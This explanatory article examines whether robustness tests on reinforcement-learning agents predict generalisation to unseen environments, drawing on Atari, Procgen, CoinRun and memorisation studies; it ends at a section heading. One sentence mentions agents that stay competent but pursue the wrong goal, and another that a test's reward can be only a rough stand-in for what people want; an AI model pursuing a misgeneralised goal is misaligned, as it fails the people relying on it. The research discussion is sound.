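# Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms as a Proxy for Generalisation to Unseen Environments

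## What generalisation and robustness mean, and why generalisation is hard to measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent acts in an environment, which is defined by its states, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, until the average return is high. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and video games and to control simulated walking robots.

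An agent that does well in its training environment may do badly in others, and for years researchers rarely checked for this. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that research on popular benchmarks, such as Atari games and robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, tested each policy in exactly the environment where it had trained. Generalisation is, roughly, performance in environments that the agent did not meet in training. It is hard to measure because researchers usually cannot sample those environments in advance. Instead, they often disturb the training environment, for instance by adding noise to the observations or weight to the robot, and record how well performance holds up. This measures robustness, which they use as a proxy for generalisation because they expect it to predict how the agent will perform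 in unseen environments.

### Contexts and zero-shot generalisation

The standard model of a single environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent sees only part of the state, for example a camera image of an object but not its weight, the model is a partially observable MDP.

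A single MDP describes only one environment, so representing new ones takes a family of MDPs. A contextual Markov decision process is such a family, indexed by a context c. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, the context is drawn from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and stays constant until the episode ends. It can change the starting states, transitions, observations and rewards, but not the set of actions. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, the context is the seed, the number from which a program generates a level. For a self-driving car, it would include the weather, time of day, road surface and destination. Many authors use a narrower family. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for example, uses a context that alters only physical properties such as gravity and friction, and the agent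 never observes it directly.

Write R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in context c. Training contexts come from one distribution, p_train, and test contexts from another, p_test, which may or may not be similar. Zero-shot generalisation is the expected return over the test contexts:

J_test(π) = E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from p_test.

"Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice in the test contexts. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this condition to distinguish the problem from transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent may spend several episodes adjusting to the change. A zero-shot agent with memory may still adapt within a single episode.

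With J_train(π) for the same average over the training contexts, the generalisation gap is

G(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π).

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) uses a stricter version, the expected difference between the average return over n training contexts and the average over the full distribution they were sampled from. This isolates what the agent loses by training on only a sample and excludes any shift to a different distribution.

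An agent with a smaller generalisation gap can still perform worse in the test contexts. An agent that scores 90 in training and 70 in testing has a gap of 20, while one that scores 60 and 55 has a gap of 5. A policy that acts at random has a gap near zero. If the test contexts are easier than the training contexts, the gap can be small even when the agent generalises poorly. Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap only as a supplement to the test return, for breaking ties or when someone needs assurance that performance in deployment will not fall far below performance in training.

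Test contexts also differ in how far they lie from the training contexts. In an example from the same survey, training keeps gravity at 1 while friction varies between 0.5 and 1, or keeps friction at 1 while gravity varies between 0.5 and 1. Testing at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because the setting lies inside the range used in training. Testing with both at 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation, because training included each value but never the two together. Testing at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, where Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to succeed without built-in prior knowledge. Current work often reports these cases separately. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses 20 contexts for training, 20 for testing inside the training range and 20 for testing outside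 it.

### Robustness as an average, a minimum or a loss

A claim of robustness needs a stated set of perturbations. Each perturbation u is a change to the observations, actions, dynamics, rewards or layout, and R(π, u) is the policy's return under that change. Average robustness is the mean of R(π, u) over the set, weighted by how often each perturbation occurs. Worst-case robustness is the smallest R(π, u) in the set. Methods in the subfield of robust reinforcement learning train policies for the worst case over a set of environments, called an uncertainty set.

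Average return and minimum return can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy earns 90, 90 and 30 under three perturbations, and another earns 65 under each. The first has a higher average (70 against 65) but a much lower minimum (30 against 65). Many papers also report robustness as a loss, the undisturbed return minus the disturbed return, which can change the ranking again.

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a kind of average, the area under the curve of return against disturbance strength. To calculate it, they raise the strength in equal steps, multiply the return at each strength by the step size, and add up the products. They also define generalisation as robustness to a distribution of environments and to the noise within them. On that definition, generalisation does not have to be inferred from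 robustness, but the tester may still have the wrong distribution.

Recent work uses the labels no more consistently. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "generalization test" for 1,000 held-out grid layouts and "robustness test" for six classes of terrain for a simulated walker, with 128 generated terrains in each class, although both test the agent on varied environments. It is more useful to define robustness as performance under changes the tester chose, and generalisation as performance in the environments the agent will actually meet. The two coincide only if the tester drew the changes from those environments.

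### One policy or a whole algorithm

Saying that an agent is robust is different from saying that an algorithm produces robust agents. The first claim is about one trained policy, and a researcher can test it by running that policy in many environments. The second is about a training procedure, whose result varies with the random numbers used to set the network's initial weights, choose the agent's exploratory actions and order the training data. Repeating the training with a different random seed produces a different policy. (This seed is separate from the seed of a Procgen level.) Testing one policy in a thousand environments therefore gives a researcher a lot of information about that policy but very little about what the next training run would produce.

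The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". Across n independent runs, the standard error of the mean score is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two algorithms, with a 5% false-positive rate, a researcher needs about 15.7 × s²/Δ² runs of each. If s is 5 percentage points, this means 16 runs for a difference of 5 points and nearly 100 for a difference of 2. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning practice, gets the same two figures from its own run-to-run variance and adds that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

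Results from a small number of runs can also be misleading with no sign that anything is wrong. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and then checked what fewer seeds would have shown. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval, averaged over tasks, was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar scores, so the interval was narrow, but the next 17 runs were inconsistent with it. Even the direction of an effect may depend on the seed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same training objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110.

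A comparison of robust algorithms has two sample sizes, the number of training runs and the number of test environments. Zhao and colleagues trained 12 policies for each setting and averaged 20 test episodes in each condition, which partly addresses both.

### Why nobody simply measures it

Measuring generalisation directly would be straightforward in principle. One would draw environments at random from those the agent will encounter, run the agent in each, and average the returns.

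Generalisation is hard to measure partly because nobody can list all the roads, kitchens or patients that an agent will encounter, or say how often each will occur. Zhao and colleagues consider it generally impossible to model real-world conditions accurately in advance. Good performance in training also doesn't limit how badly an agent can perform elsewhere. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) divides test contexts into reachable ones, whose states the agent could have entered during training by some sequence of actions, and unreachable ones, whose states it could not. A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state will succeed in the reachable contexts, but its performance in unreachable ones can be arbitrarily bad, according to the follow-up paper *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024). *Zero-Shot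 Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) calls generalisation from a few contexts impossible without enough structure or prior information.

Researchers can fall back on testing agents in new environments from the generator that produced the training environments. Such a test is clean, but it covers only that generator, so a high score on new Procgen levels is evidence only about Procgen levels. Kirk and colleagues observe that when a single seed determines everything about a level, an experimenter can control only how many levels the agent trains on. The experimenter can't add enemies or narrow the corridors to see which change makes the agent fail. They add that if training uses the full range of seeds apart from a few held-out ones, the test checks for little beyond memorisation.

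Returns from different environments are also hard to compare. Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes to leave a maze. A perfect agent earns −10 in one maze and −40 in another, so an average over both depends on the size of the mazes as well as the agent's skill. Researchers can rescale each return using the lowest and highest possible values for its environment, as the 2026 hypernetworks study does, but those values are unknown for an environment that nobody has seen.

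An agent may also score low because it lacks information that training cannot supply. Irpan and Song give the example of a simulated robot that observes the positions and speeds of its joints but not the strength of gravity. The best action depends on gravity, and a single observation does not reveal how strong it is, so no policy without memory can be optimal under both strong and weak gravity. They propose that a single policy should be optimal in all of a benchmark's training and test environments, which they call the principle of unchanged optimality. Scores on a benchmark that breaks this principle do not separate a failure to generalise from a lack of information.

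Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that the problem arises even when the agent observes everything. In their example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure exactly. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so using the map earns a higher return in training, and the robot learns to do that. In a new zoo, it would do better to look through the windows if it misreads maps more than 5% of the time. The map still contains the answer, but the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read it. Limited training thus makes a fully observed environment partially observed from the agent's perspective. As a result, behaviour that earns the highest return in the training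 contexts can lower the return in new ones, even when both come from the same distribution.

Now suppose that a tester could overcome all of this and draw at random from the right environments. Precision would still be expensive. If a policy succeeds in 80% of n environments, with one episode in each, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n).

With 50 environments, the margin is 11 percentage points, so a true rate anywhere between 69% and 91% fits the result. With 1,000 environments, it is 2.5 points. The formula is unreliable near 100%, where the Wilson interval works better. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports a Wilson interval of 92.9% to 100% for 50 successes in 50 training runs. The same arithmetic applies to environments, so success in all 50 test environments is compatible with a true failure rate of about one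 in fourteen.

Running more episodes in the same environments does not solve the problem. With m episodes in each of n environments, the variance of the estimated success rate is V/n + W/(nm), where V is the variance of the success rate between environments and W is the average variance between episodes within one environment. More episodes per environment shrink only the second term. If V and W each make up half of the total variance in the 80% case, or 0.08 each, then 20 episodes in each of 50 environments give a margin of 8 points, and no number of extra episodes in those environments would bring it below 7.8. Spreading the same 1,000 episodes over 1,000 environments reduces the margin to 2.5 points. If the agent either always or never solves a given environment, repeating episodes does not reduce the margin at all. *Active Curriculum Refinement* therefore uses its test episodes efficiently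 by running one on each of 1,000 layouts. The hypernetworks study runs ten episodes in each of only 20 test contexts, which can leave a margin as wide as 17.5 points at a success rate of 80%.

Finally, a test set becomes a worse measure of generalisation the more it is reused. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 versions of its agent on the same 50 environments and keeps the version with the highest score. If all 20 have a true success rate of 80% and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 90% on average, because picking the highest score also selects for luck. In practice, the versions share some errors because they face the same environments, which makes the inflation smaller. But the designers also learn from each failure what those environments contain, and after enough rounds the environments are unseen only in the sense that the agent was never trained on them.

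### From robustness to generalisation, premise by premise

Perturbation tests avoid several of these problems. The tester needs no access to the deployment environments, can produce as many disturbed copies of the training environment as the budget allows, and usually knows what counts as a good return in them. However, the tester must then infer generalisation from robustness, and that inference rests on four premises.

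Premise 1: The agent keeps a high return under a stated set of perturbations, measured across enough environments and, if the claim is about an algorithm, enough training runs.

Premise 2 (the key premise): The perturbations represent the differences between the training environment and the unseen environments that matter for the agent's return.

Premise 3: The perturbations are at least as strong as those differences, and cover the combinations in which they occur.

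Premise 4: A high return means the same thing in the disturbed environments and in the unseen ones, namely success at the intended task.

Conclusion: The agent will keep a high return in the unseen environments.

Premise 1 is a matter of measurement, and spending more money can largely satisfy it. Premise 3 is an empirical question once somebody has named the differences. For example, a robot that copes with 10% more gravity and separately with slippery floors may fall when it meets both. Premise 4 fails where the reward in the test is only a rough stand-in for what people want, or where an agent stays competent but pursues a wrong goal (goal misgeneralisation).

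The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, which is a claim about the unseen environments, so no number of robustness scores can support it. Researchers usually choose a few disturbances that are easy to program. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), a study of how to monitor deployed agents, uses eight: three levels of noise on the actions, two on the observations, two strengths of push to the torso and one increase in gravity. Applied to 21 agents, these make 168 trials, but the study describes the space of possible perturbations in such control tasks as effectively unbounded. Eight perturbations are a sample of what an agent will meet in deployment only if the rule for choosing them reflects how disturbances arise there, and ease of programming does not.

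It is still reasonable to expect the inference from robustness to generalisation to work. A policy that depends on a coincidence in its training environment is likely to fail when that coincidence no longer holds, whatever the cause, and a disturbance is an easy way to remove many coincidences at once. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this in 2019. Policies trained with varied masses, friction and gravity often also coped better with noise in the observations and actions, despite not being trained for it.

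How well a robustness test supports a claim about generalisation depends on whether it disturbs the coincidental correlation the agent relies on. In *Explore-Go*, agents learned to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid in four training tasks, each with its own background colour and starting position. Along the best routes, the colour was perfectly correlated with the correct move. An agent that trained mainly on those routes failed when the colour was new, while a variant that first explored the rest of the grid, and so saw each colour paired with every move, succeeded. Changing the background colour would have exposed the first agent's failure, but the agent could easily have passed a test that lengthened the arms of the cross and kept each arm's colour the same.

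Recent results with robots support the same conclusion. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robot arms, further trained one such model on ten disturbed demonstrations for each of eight tasks, then tested it on tasks left out of this training. The model learned from demonstrations rather than by trial and error, so the result bears on reinforcement learning only by analogy. It averaged 70.1% on the benchmark's robustness measure, against 28.0% to 47.9% for existing policies, but this average hides large differences between disturbances. The model scored 96.3% with obstacles in the arm's path, 91.7% with changes to the robot's own state, 73.2% when the receiving object had moved, and 20.8% when the camera's calibration had changed. The kinds of disturbance were the same in training and testing, which is the most favourable case for premise 2, yet robustness to changes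 in camera calibration hardly carried over to new tasks.

Perturbation tests are also better at rejecting agents than at approving them. If an agent fails under a disturbance that is certain to occur in deployment, such as slight sensor noise, the failure is direct evidence that it will have trouble there, with no further assumptions needed. Success under the same disturbance removes only one of an unknown number of reasons for concern.

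### Correlation as a test of the proxy

Premise 2 is hard to check by argument, but researchers can test the inference as a whole. They score many agents on robustness and on held-out environments, then check whether the two scores correlate. The held-out environments have to be chosen independently of the perturbations in the robustness test, or the scores will correlate simply because they measure the same thing.

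Two measures of agreement are common. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. It is the sum of the products of the two scores' deviations from their means, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, and runs from −1 to 1. Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, replaces each score by its place in the order. Where there are no ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an agent's two places and n the number of agents. Here are five invented agents:

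| Agent | Robustness score | Held-out score | Place by robustness | Place by held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 64 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 84 | 62 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 82 | 70 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 80 | 66 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.98, but nearly all of that comes from agent E, which performs badly on both measures. The squared differences in rank are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0, so the rank correlation is 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. Among the four agents that anyone would consider deploying, the rank correlation is −0.6, and the most robust is the second worst at generalising. A proxy can thus separate very poor agents from competent ones and still be useless, or even misleading, for choosing among the competent ones. Five agents are also too few, because only a perfectly matching or perfectly reversed order would reach the conventional 5% level of significance.

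The definition of robustness matters as much as the choice of coefficient. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained agents to throw a ball into a box with a simulated arm. The agents trained on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100 starting configurations and were tested on 100 new ones, with and without noise in the observations. Returns in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

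| Starting configurations in training | Held-out return, no noise | Held-out return, noise variance 0.2 | Loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99.1 | −114.8 | 15.7 |
| 2 | −74.4 | −100.0 | 25.6 |
| 5 | −52.3 | −106.3 | 54.0 |
| 10 | −52.7 | −103.0 | 50.3 |
| 100 | −49.8 | −93.7 | 43.9 |

If robustness means the return under noise, its rank correlation with the undisturbed held-out return is 0.6, or 1.0 at half that noise variance. If robustness means a small drop in return under noise, the correlation is −0.7, and the agent trained on a single configuration ranks as the most robust of the five because it had so little performance to lose. The positive correlation may also mislead, because an agent that throws well will tend to score well with and without noise. General competence can therefore make the two returns correlate even if resistance to noise has no bearing on generalisation.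 A fairer test compares agents with about the same training return. Weltevrede and colleagues showed in 2023 that such agents exist. In a small grid world, longer exploration raised the return from new starting states but left the training return almost unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on a different proxy, the training return, which most of the field then used to pick the best algorithm. They correlated the training return with the area-under-the-curve score for robustness across seven variants of one algorithm, PPO, in five simulated tasks under four kinds of disturbance. Of the 20 correlations, 18 were negative, the strongest at −0.946. The individual values are weak evidence, because a Pearson coefficient from seven points has to exceed roughly 0.75 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and only three of the 20 do. The general direction is stronger evidence, though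 the 20 correlations are not independent, since they all use the same seven variants. Practice has since changed, and by 2026 the hypernetworks study described separate sets of training and test contexts as the standard protocol.

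## Random noise and held-out game levels

Many early results in deep reinforcement learning come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that lets agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. Neither the console nor its emulator had a source of randomness. Almost every game began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same score. An agent could therefore do well by finding one good sequence of actions and replaying it without looking at the screen.

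Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, demonstrated the problem with an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. Because the game never varies, one attempt is enough to learn a sequence's score. Under an earlier evaluation protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. *Frog Soup* (2025) used a similar search program in Frogger, which copied the state of the game at every frame and tried each of the five available actions. The results suggest that a memorised sequence could score 32 to 36 points with the usual four lives.

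### Sticky actions and random starts

To discourage replay, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions. At each time step, the environment may ignore the agent's new action and repeat the previous one. With stickiness ς, the action that takes effect is

A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς, or a_{t−1} with probability ς.

The designers set ς to 0.25. This disturbance is mild because Atari agents typically choose a new action only every four or five frames, while the old action has a fresh 25% chance of continuing at each frame until the new one takes effect. With four frames per choice, the old action lasts all four frames only once in 256 choices. The designers kept the disturbance mild because they did not want it to hurt algorithms that did not exploit determinism.

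In Asterix, sticky actions cut the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308, and in Space Invaders from 1,432 to 148. DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen, went from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. Both algorithms trained and played with sticky actions, so the comparison shows that the Brute cannot learn in a noisy game. It does not measure how noise affects a policy that has already been trained.

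Random starts are the main alternative to sticky actions. The tester either makes the agent wait for a random number of steps at the start or starts it partway through a game that a human has played. Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions because the game stays deterministic after a random start, so methods like the Brute still perform well. In Freeway, waiting at the start has no effect.

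Researchers designed these procedures to test whether an agent reacts to what is on the screen, which is narrower than testing whether it can play a level it has never seen. Practice still varies. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses sticky actions in all 57 of its Atari games, while *AtariBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, turns them off to remove randomness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) turns sticky actions off to measure generalisation to modified Atari games, and on to check robustness to noise separately. Some newer environments hardly need added noise. In *DSLE* (2026), built on the game Dark Souls, ten runs replayed the same actions from the same saved state and had diverged by step 12.

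### Agents that memorise and still pass

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested whether this kind of noise exposes agents that have memorised their training levels. (The ball-throwing study was by a different Zhang.) Their agents moved around a grid containing five objects. Two objects added 1 point each, two subtracted 1 point each, and the fifth added 0.1 and ended the episode, so the maximum score was 2.1. Agents lost 1 point if they ran out of time after 200 steps. The simplest mazes were empty rooms of 9 × 9 cells, and the others measured 13 × 13 and contained either eight scattered blocks or a network of tunnels. Each level's number determined its layout, and the researchers used separate sets of numbers for training and testing.

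In a second version, they flipped the sign of each object's reward at random and kept the result fixed for that level. With a flipping probability of 0.5, an object's type gives no clue to its value, so an agent can do well only by remembering each level. These are the average returns in the empty rooms, for the three best of 20 training runs in each setting:

| Training levels | Training return | Held-out return | Training return, random rewards | Held-out return, random rewards |
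|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, all these agents played their training levels perfectly, but those trained on ten levels performed very poorly in new ones. The random rewards show how much a network can memorise, here nearly everything about 1,000 levels.

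Zhang and colleagues then tried to prevent memorisation with noise, training agents with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. In the empty rooms, held-out scores improved slightly, but agents still learned even the random rewards almost perfectly. In the rooms with blocks, combining both kinds of noise made large numbers of random-reward levels harder to memorise. In the tunnels, the combination raised held-out scores, but agents still overfitted seriously.

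They also tested whether noise could detect memorisation by training agents without noise and adding it only when testing them on their training levels. Under sticky actions, agents trained on ten rooms scored almost the same as agents trained on 10,000 at every value of ς, although the first group failed in new rooms and the second played them almost perfectly. If noise could detect memorisation, the agents trained on ten rooms should have scored much worse. Random starts were no better at detecting memorisation in the empty rooms. The robustness score therefore did not predict which of these agents would generalise.

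Very strong noise did not help either. At ς = 0.99, an agent trained on ten tunnel mazes could still earn the full reward, because the environment repeated the action the agent had proposed one step earlier, which usually still made sense. When the environment instead repeated the action it had last carried out, high stickiness kept every agent standing still, so good and bad agents both failed.

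An agent trained on ten tunnel mazes coped with sticky actions, but in one episode it started in an unfamiliar part of a maze it had trained on and stayed trapped in a corner until time ran out. An agent trained on 10,000 mazes handled the same start easily. But in another episode, a sticky action pushed the agent trained on 10,000 mazes onto an object worth −1, and it finished about a point behind the agent that had memorised ten. Zhang and colleagues picked these episodes by hand. They expect such bad luck to affect all agents about equally often, so it should make scores noisier without favouring either agent on average.

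A third agent had trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards. It passed with sticky actions and with random starts because it had learned both how to navigate and which objects to collect in each level. Its poor held-out score reflects missing information as well as memorisation, since no agent could know the values of the objects in a new random-reward level. Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality is meant to exclude this problem of missing information. Even so, the results show that neither kind of noise reveals how much an agent relies on memory.

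### Why noise misses a complete memoriser

Suppose an agent has trained in 100 mazes of 81 cells each. It recognises every maze by its walls and has stored the right move for every cell, 8,100 moves in all. A tester then adds sticky actions, so the environment sometimes repeats the agent's last move and carries it one cell past a turn. The agent has a stored move for that cell too, so it steps back and continues, having lost two steps. On a route with six turns, about one and a half will go wrong on average, adding around three steps. A random start does no more damage, since the agent has a move for every cell. The agent still reaches the exit in all 100 mazes, but in a new maze it has no stored moves and no method for working one out.

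A second agent instead looks at the walls and works out the shortest route. If each cell has only one best move, the two agents make the same move in every cell of the 100 mazes. Any test that keeps them inside those mazes will give them the same expected score, however strong the noise and however many episodes the tester runs, but testing them on a single new maze would reveal the difference.

Noise changes which states an agent visits within a maze but leaves the maze itself the same. The test still draws every context c from p_train, while generalisation depends on contexts drawn from p_test. The inference from robustness to generalisation therefore fails at Premise 2, because random errors in the agent's actions do not represent a change in the maze's walls.

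Noise can reveal failures in agents whose memory is less complete. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives the example of a corridor with positions 0 to 6. The agent starts at position 2 and must collect a key at the left end, then open a door at the right end. In normal play it never reaches position 3 without the key, so it can learn to head right from there without checking whether it has the key. *Breaking Habits* calls this kind of mistake a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation, meaning that the agent cannot cope with an unusual route through the same environment. The cause is policy confounding, described in *Bad Habits* (2023), in which the agent relies on a coincidence created by its own routine.

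How well a test exposes this habit depends on how far it moves the agent from its routine. Suppose a tester replaces one action in ten with a random step left or right. In 5% of episodes, the first step will go the wrong way and the agent will then walk to the door without the key. Later random steps rarely matter, so the agent succeeds about 95% of the time and looks robust. If the tester instead starts the agent at a random position without the key, it fails from four of the seven positions.

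What a noise test can detect therefore depends on what the agent has stored:

| What the agent has learned | Under sticky actions | From random starts | In new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of actions | Fails | Often passes | Fails |
| The right moves along its usual routes | Usually passes | Fails | Fails |
| The right move for every cell of every training maze | Passes | Passes | Fails |
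| A method for finding a route | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The Brute belongs in the first row and the agent trained on ten tunnel mazes in the second. Real networks rarely fit a row exactly, because a network that has memorised one maze will often make sensible moves in a similar one. A tester cannot tell from noise alone how far this partial transfer extends.

### New levels in CoinRun

Procedural generation, which builds levels from seeds, lets a tester change the maze itself. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the platform game CoinRun for this purpose. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacles, some of which move. The coin is the only reward. For each level, the generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of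 sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, with five runs for each. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers used a small network and a deeper one called IMPALA, and measured the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
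|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, agents solved nearly every level they had practised but only two thirds of new ones. As the small network's training set grew to 16,000 levels, its training score fell by ten points while its score on new levels rose by 21, so choosing among those agents by training score would have selected the one that did worst on new levels. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In another set of experiments, agents navigated mazes of up to 25 × 25 cells while seeing only the 9 × 9 patch around them. They solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000, and needed 64,000 to reach 98%.

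The same study tried adding randomness during training on a fixed set of 500 levels. In one version, the environment replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one with probability ε. In the other, a larger bonus in the training objective encouraged the agent to act less predictably. Both raised scores in new levels by a similar amount, and by more than any other technique tested, including dropout and altering parts of the image. The gain is well supported, but the ranking is less so because agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation).

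Zhang and colleagues found only small benefits from training with noise in their empty rooms, so the two studies differ on how much it helps. They used different games, networks and kinds of noise, and Cobbe and colleagues expected the effect to vary a lot between environments. Noise plausibly helps by taking the agent through more of each level and breaking some of the coincidental patterns along its usual route. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) applies this idea in the Explore-Go method, which starts each training episode wherever a period of pure exploration has left the agent. A noisy score in the training levels would not have revealed any of these gains. Cobbe and colleagues measured theirs on held-out levels.

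*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the same group's approach to the 16 games of the Procgen suite, where agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. Actions in these games have deterministic effects, so the suite can expose memorisation without any noise. The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in Atari. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but presenting the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. The researchers judged that sticky actions address this problem only superficially, because the agent keeps meeting nearly identical states.

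Held-out levels have since become standard in work with Procgen. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains on the first 200 levels of each game in the easy setting and draws its test levels from an unlimited set of later ones. In CoinRun, however, the coin is at the far right of every training and test level, so neither the training score nor the test score shows whether an agent would follow the coin if someone moved it.

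### Predicting held-out scores from network weights

Another proxy uses the weights of the agent's network and needs no perturbation. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) trained many agents with PPO, measured each one's average reward in unseen levels, and then trained a second network to predict that score from the agent's weights. One version of the predictor treats the weights as an image, and the other uses summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as variance and percentiles.

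In a Minigrid task where the agent crosses walls through gaps, the predicted and measured scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.941 for the image version and 0.885 for the statistics. In CoinRun the correlations were 0.423 for the image version and 0.568 for the statistics. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit to the predictions would explain 78% to 89% of the variation in held-out scores in Minigrid, but only 18% to 32% in CoinRun.

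The Minigrid figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Moulin and colleagues trained each agent in a single environment, partly to obtain a wide range of scores, including some from agents that did not generalise at all. A wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve, as the very poor agent E did in the invented example. Minigrid also had too few distinct layouts, so they added random noise to the observations to ensure that the test observations were new. The held-out score therefore partly measures robustness to noise, and the maze memoriser shows how different that can be from coping with a new layout.

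CoinRun offers a cleaner test because new seeds give new levels without added noise. However, each of the 3,000 CoinRun agents trained on 20 levels for only 150,000 steps, about 1/1,700 of the training in the original CoinRun experiments. After so little training, the agents may differ mainly in how much they have learned, and weights tend to change as training proceeds. Moulin and colleagues do not compare their predictions with the simplest alternative, which is to predict from each agent's score on its own training levels. Without that comparison, a correlation of 0.568 does not show that the weights contain information about generalisation beyond general competence.

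They provide somewhat stronger evidence by adding the statistics-based predictor's output to the training objective, so that PPO also favoured weights with a high predicted score. Across 30 agents of each kind, the modified version got more reward on average in new levels than ordinary PPO in both games. This suggests that the predictor's output contains useful information. However, they tried several strengths for the added term and kept the one that improved generalisation most, which favours their method unless they used separate levels to choose it.

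Training the predictor also requires the kind of data it would need to replace, namely scores from many agents in held-out environments. In these experiments, those environments came from the same game as the ones used to judge the predictions. Moulin and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each game and selected different statistics for each, with three from the network's first layer for Minigrid and none from that layer for CoinRun. There is therefore little reason to expect a predictor trained on one game to work in another, let alone in an environment that nobody can sample.

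## Changed physics in simulated robots

The physics of a simulated robot can change by degrees, whereas a game level is either in the training set or outside it. A torso can be 5% or 50% heavier than in training, and a floor can be slightly or much more slippery. A researcher can therefore say how far a new environment is from the training one and, under some assumptions, prove a limit on how much return the agent can lose there. This makes changed physics one of the best settings for inferring generalisation from robustness.

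### Forces that stand in for modelling errors

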